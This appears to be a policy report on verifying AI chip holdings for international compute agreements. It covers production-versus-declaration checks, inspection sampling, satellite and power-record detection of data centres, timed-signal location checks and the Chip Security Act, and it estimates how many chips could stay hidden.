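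Monitoring is expected to work for declared chips if owners gather them in monitored buildings, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires. Inspectors could watch the chips with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If doubts remained, inspectors could switch off a whole building. New chips are also manageable to track because so few factories make them, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

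Finding undeclared chips is the hardest part of monitoring, and it gets harder as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Yet existing proposals address this problem the least. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare contain no measures for finding hidden chips. If the authorities tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only at the start of the agreement.

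This division is useful, but Koopmanschap and Barten are too confident about the first two sub-problems. They leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Halting production at TSMC is technically simple but would stop nearly all of the world's supply of AI chips. Governments would be unlikely to do that over a few thousand missing chips, so they need less drastic ways to keep track of production.

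### Checking production against declared holdings

The most basic check is to compare the chips that holders declare with the number they should have:

expected holdings = earlier holdings + production + imports − exports − destroyed chips

Suppose a factory makes a million chips in a quarter. By the end, data centres have confirmed receiving 900,000, and warehouses and carriers account for another 90,000. The paperwork for the other 10,000 may be late, or the chips may have been stolen for use in a cluster. If the office has serial numbers, it can ask the last recorded holder of each missing chip where the chip went, but if it has only totals, it must wait to see whether the gap closes.

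Ordinary installation delays can create a very large gap between the number of chips sold and the number in operation. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. In a gap of four to eight million, 10,000 missing chips could easily go unnoticed. The register therefore needs entries for chips in transit, in storage and awaiting installation.

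The office can also check whether factories are reporting all their chips. Nvidia's B200 contains eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose a packager reports making a million B200s and spoiling 4% of its memory stacks. It should have used about 8.33 million stacks. If memory makers' records show that it bought 8.8 million and it has none in storage, the missing stacks would be enough for about 56,000 unreported chips.

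Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* makes a similar comparison from public data. It estimates how much processor capacity, packaging and memory the four largest American chip designers used, then subtracts that from world supply. In late 2024, about 38% of the memory was left over, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect. Companies could later use such a stockpile to make chips outside the register.

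But Epoch AI's estimates are too rough to catch a small diversion. For all of 2025, its model gives a chance of about 5% that the four designers used more memory than the world produced, which is impossible. Even a 1% error in a year's production would be far larger than a 10,000-chip cluster. The office would need the factories' own records, and inspectors to check them.

### Inspecting declared sites

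Inspectors don't have to examine every chip to detect a large fraud. If 1% of the chips at a site are missing or fake, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The size of the site hardly matters:

| Share of chips missing or fake | Missing from a site of 100,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | about 30 |
| 1% | 1,000 | about 300 |
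| 0.1% | 100 | about 3,000 |

Inspectors have to choose the sample themselves and verify each chip's identity. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case show why they shouldn't rely on labels. They could instead have the chip sign a random message with its secret key, then perform a calculation that a slower chip couldn't finish in time.

Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's study would deal with unregistered buildings by allowing challenge inspections, in which one side demands access to a suspicious site. Inspectors would still need a reason to suspect that site, and the main physical evidence is satellite images and power records.

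### Satellite images

Large AI data centres have cooling equipment with rows of fans, backup generators and an electrical substation, all visible from above. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. To find them, Epoch AI usually starts with a news report or building permit, then looks at images of the area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched pictures of the county for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled Amazon's site in Indiana.

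Cooling equipment also indicates a site's size. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. From these, its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. The model is usually less precise, and about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

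Converting power into compute adds another error. A site with 100 megawatts for its computers could run about 69,000 H100s or about 49,000 B200s. The B200s would provide as much compute as about 112,000 H100s, 1.6 times what the site would have with H100s. The building may look the same from above in either case, so inspections or sales records are needed to establish which chips are inside.

For small sites, the images are much less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what a searcher would see at three sizes:

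| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Where similar equipment is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A few small outdoor units | Ordinary commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore suspicious. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on many shops and offices.

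Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The evidence is one small study by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to recognise data centres in images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. A classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The study therefore shows that small sites are harder to find, but not that the limit is exactly 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

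Some data centres could exceed 10 megawatts and still be hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat, but an owner who wanted to hide a cluster might accept the extra cost.

### Power records

Electricity records work best for checking sites that owners have already declared. Suppose a data centre has registered 10,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, the site would have a capacity of about 19 megawatts. Large AI data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity, so its meter should show an average of about 11 to 15 megawatts. If the average is 25 megawatts, the site probably has undeclared chips or many other computers. If it is 3 megawatts, the chips may be idle or missing.

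Finding undeclared sites is harder. AI clusters often draw steady power, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and smelters. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. That estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out many in China and many that companies run for themselves.

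Suppose 1,000 sites draw at least 10 megawatts steadily and five of them hide AI clusters. A test that detects 95% of clusters and wrongly flags 5% of other sites would correctly flag about five sites and raise about 50 false alarms. Inspectors could visit all 55 sites. If the search covered a million customers who use about 100 kilowatts each, the same test would raise about 50,000 false alarms.

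*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no published study measures the real rate of false alarms. It also reports that training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, about as much as a mid-sized commercial customer uses.

Satellite images and power records can each reveal data centres that the other misses. A data centre that looks like a warehouse may still have unusual electricity use, and a cluster with its own gas turbines may have exhaust stacks that satellites can see. But an owner can hide a cluster from both methods by putting it inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Getting power records also requires help from the electricity company, which may belong to the government that is hiding the chips.

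### Location checks by timed signal

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay gives a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond through air and 200 km through ordinary optical fibre. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer 4 milliseconds after querying a chip, the chip is at most 600 km away, or 400 km if the signal went through fibre. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there.

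The check can't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore and parts of Indonesia are also within 400 km. Internet cable routes are usually indirect, and routers and the chip itself add delays. Each extra millisecond increases the maximum distance by 100 to 150 km. Using several trusted computers in different places can narrow the area, but it would still be hard to distinguish a data centre in Johor, at Malaysia's southern tip, from one 25 km away in Singapore, because that distance adds only a quarter of a millisecond in fibre.

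A smuggler can delay an answer but can't speed it up. If the chip is in Shenzhen and a computer in Kuala Lumpur forwards the messages, the round trip still takes at least 17 milliseconds. To pass the check, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in another device near the trusted computer. A government laboratory might find this worthwhile, but it would be too difficult for most smugglers if the key is well protected.

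The most common problem will probably be chips that do not respond to location checks. Such a chip may be broken, in storage or in a cluster that its owner has disconnected from the internet for security. The office should set a deadline for a response and inspect the site if the deadline passes. It would notice a missing chip much sooner with weekly checks than with monthly reports. Location checks do not detect remote access, because a chip in Malaysia can pass every check while a customer in Shanghai uses it.

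### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that leave the United States. As introduced, the act would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require a location-verification mechanism on every covered chip before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The department would have to choose methods that were already feasible, so it could accept software rather than wait for new chip designs.

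Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was not at its declared location, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require licence holders to supply the information. This would give the United States a legal basis for a register of exported chips, though the department would not have to create one.

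As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed the defence package that is due to include the bill. If the president signed it at the end of December and the 180-day deadline stayed in the text, the requirement would be due by about the end of June 2027.

Even then, location checks would cover a minority of the world's compute. The 2025 text applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it leaves out chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. It also leaves out Huawei's chips, and chips already abroad until someone transfers them. The act would help catch smugglers, but a general register would still need reports from American owners.

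### Licences that the chip enforces

A chip could also enforce a licence by stopping when its permitted amount of computation runs out. One design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would put about 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. Each circuit would count down an allowance and block essential functions until the owner obtained a new licence. A smuggled chip would then become useless within weeks or months. The H100 already has counters that record calculations, but they are designed for finding faults, and an owner might tamper with them. The review rates such metering as needing further research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and chips already in use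 would still lack it.

### How many chips could stay hidden

Until then, the authorities have to find hidden chips through records, images, power data and informants. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

A single hidden site with a million H100-equivalents is very unlikely, because it would be about as large as Stargate in Abilene. Many smaller hidden sites are a more realistic danger. Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide in one place, but that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if the owner is trying to conceal them.

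A cluster of 10,000 chips is only 0.05% of 20.2 million, so a register that was 99.9% complete could miss two such clusters. Together, they could do a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a year, or the 10^24 FLOP run that the draft treaty forbids in about 17.5 hours.

| Share of compute registered | H100-equivalents missing | Clusters of 10,000 | Time for a Grok 4-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
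| 98.5% | 303,000 | 30 | 24 days |
| 99% | 202,000 | 20 | 5 weeks |
| 99.9% | 20,200 | 2 | 1 year |
| 99.95% | 10,100 | 1 | 2 years |

The times are based on all the missing chips working together at 40% of their rated speed. This assumption favors the cheat, because the chips may belong to many unconnected owners.

The same percentage also becomes less reassuring as production grows. If the world had 50 million H100-equivalents, a register that was 99.9% complete could miss five clusters of 10,000. More efficient chips also make each hidden site more powerful. Leading chips' performance per watt doubles about every 2.7 years, according to Epoch AI, so a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold 20,000 by the summer of 2029.

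### Plan A's tracking target

Plan A, the proposed US-Chinese agreement, accepts a larger gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the plan's creators estimate the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They would find most of them in giant data centres and trace others through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies. That would leave 303,000 of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents missing.

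Plan A's 98.5% target looks ambitious given the estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is more than twice Plan A's entire gap, so the authorities would have to find over half of the smuggled chips even if every other owner reported honestly. This is plausible if China's government helps, since it can search its own data centres and question dealers, but would be very hard otherwise.

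Plan A can tolerate the gap because its safety depends on how much compute a secret project has relative to everyone else. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029 and a secret project has around 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. The lawful projects should therefore stay far ahead, although Plan A also requires companies to publish their research, which a secret project could read. The same gap would be too large for the draft treaty, because 303,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run that the treaty forbids in about an hour.

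### Which limits a government could enforce

A government that starts a register now could enforce different rules at different sizes:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Main way to find it | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | Satellite images, power records, owners' reports | Firm limits on holdings |
| 10,000–100,000 | The same, plus informants and sales records | Quotas and permits, with inspections |
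| 1,000–10,000 | Sales records and leases | Declarations and fees |
| Fewer than 1,000 | Tracking from the factory | Rules for new chips only |

The boundaries are approximate, because they depend heavily on one small satellite study and on how hard owners try to avoid detection. They also apply to each site separately. Satellites would not reveal the 100,000 chips of a company that kept 5,000 at each of 20 sites, but the company would find it difficult to keep its purchases out of the manufacturers' records.

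By this standard, a cluster at the US remote-access threshold of 758 H100s is far too small for outside monitoring to detect. It needs about one megawatt, as much as a large hospital. BIS can enforce the threshold only through the records of chip sellers and cloud companies. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s would be even harder to monitor, and for chips already in use, enforcement would depend almost entirely on owners' honesty and on informants.

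Permits for making new chips are the easiest to enforce. Requiring a permit for each H100-equivalent held is also practical for large owners, if the office records serial numbers and checks them against sales. The office could start with companies that own more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost at least about $250 million at $25,000 each. Permits for calculations should wait until chips have reliable built-in meters.

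All these permits would also require China to register Huawei's production. If China refused, the United States and its allies could still use permits to divide compute among their own companies, but they could not enforce a worldwide cap.
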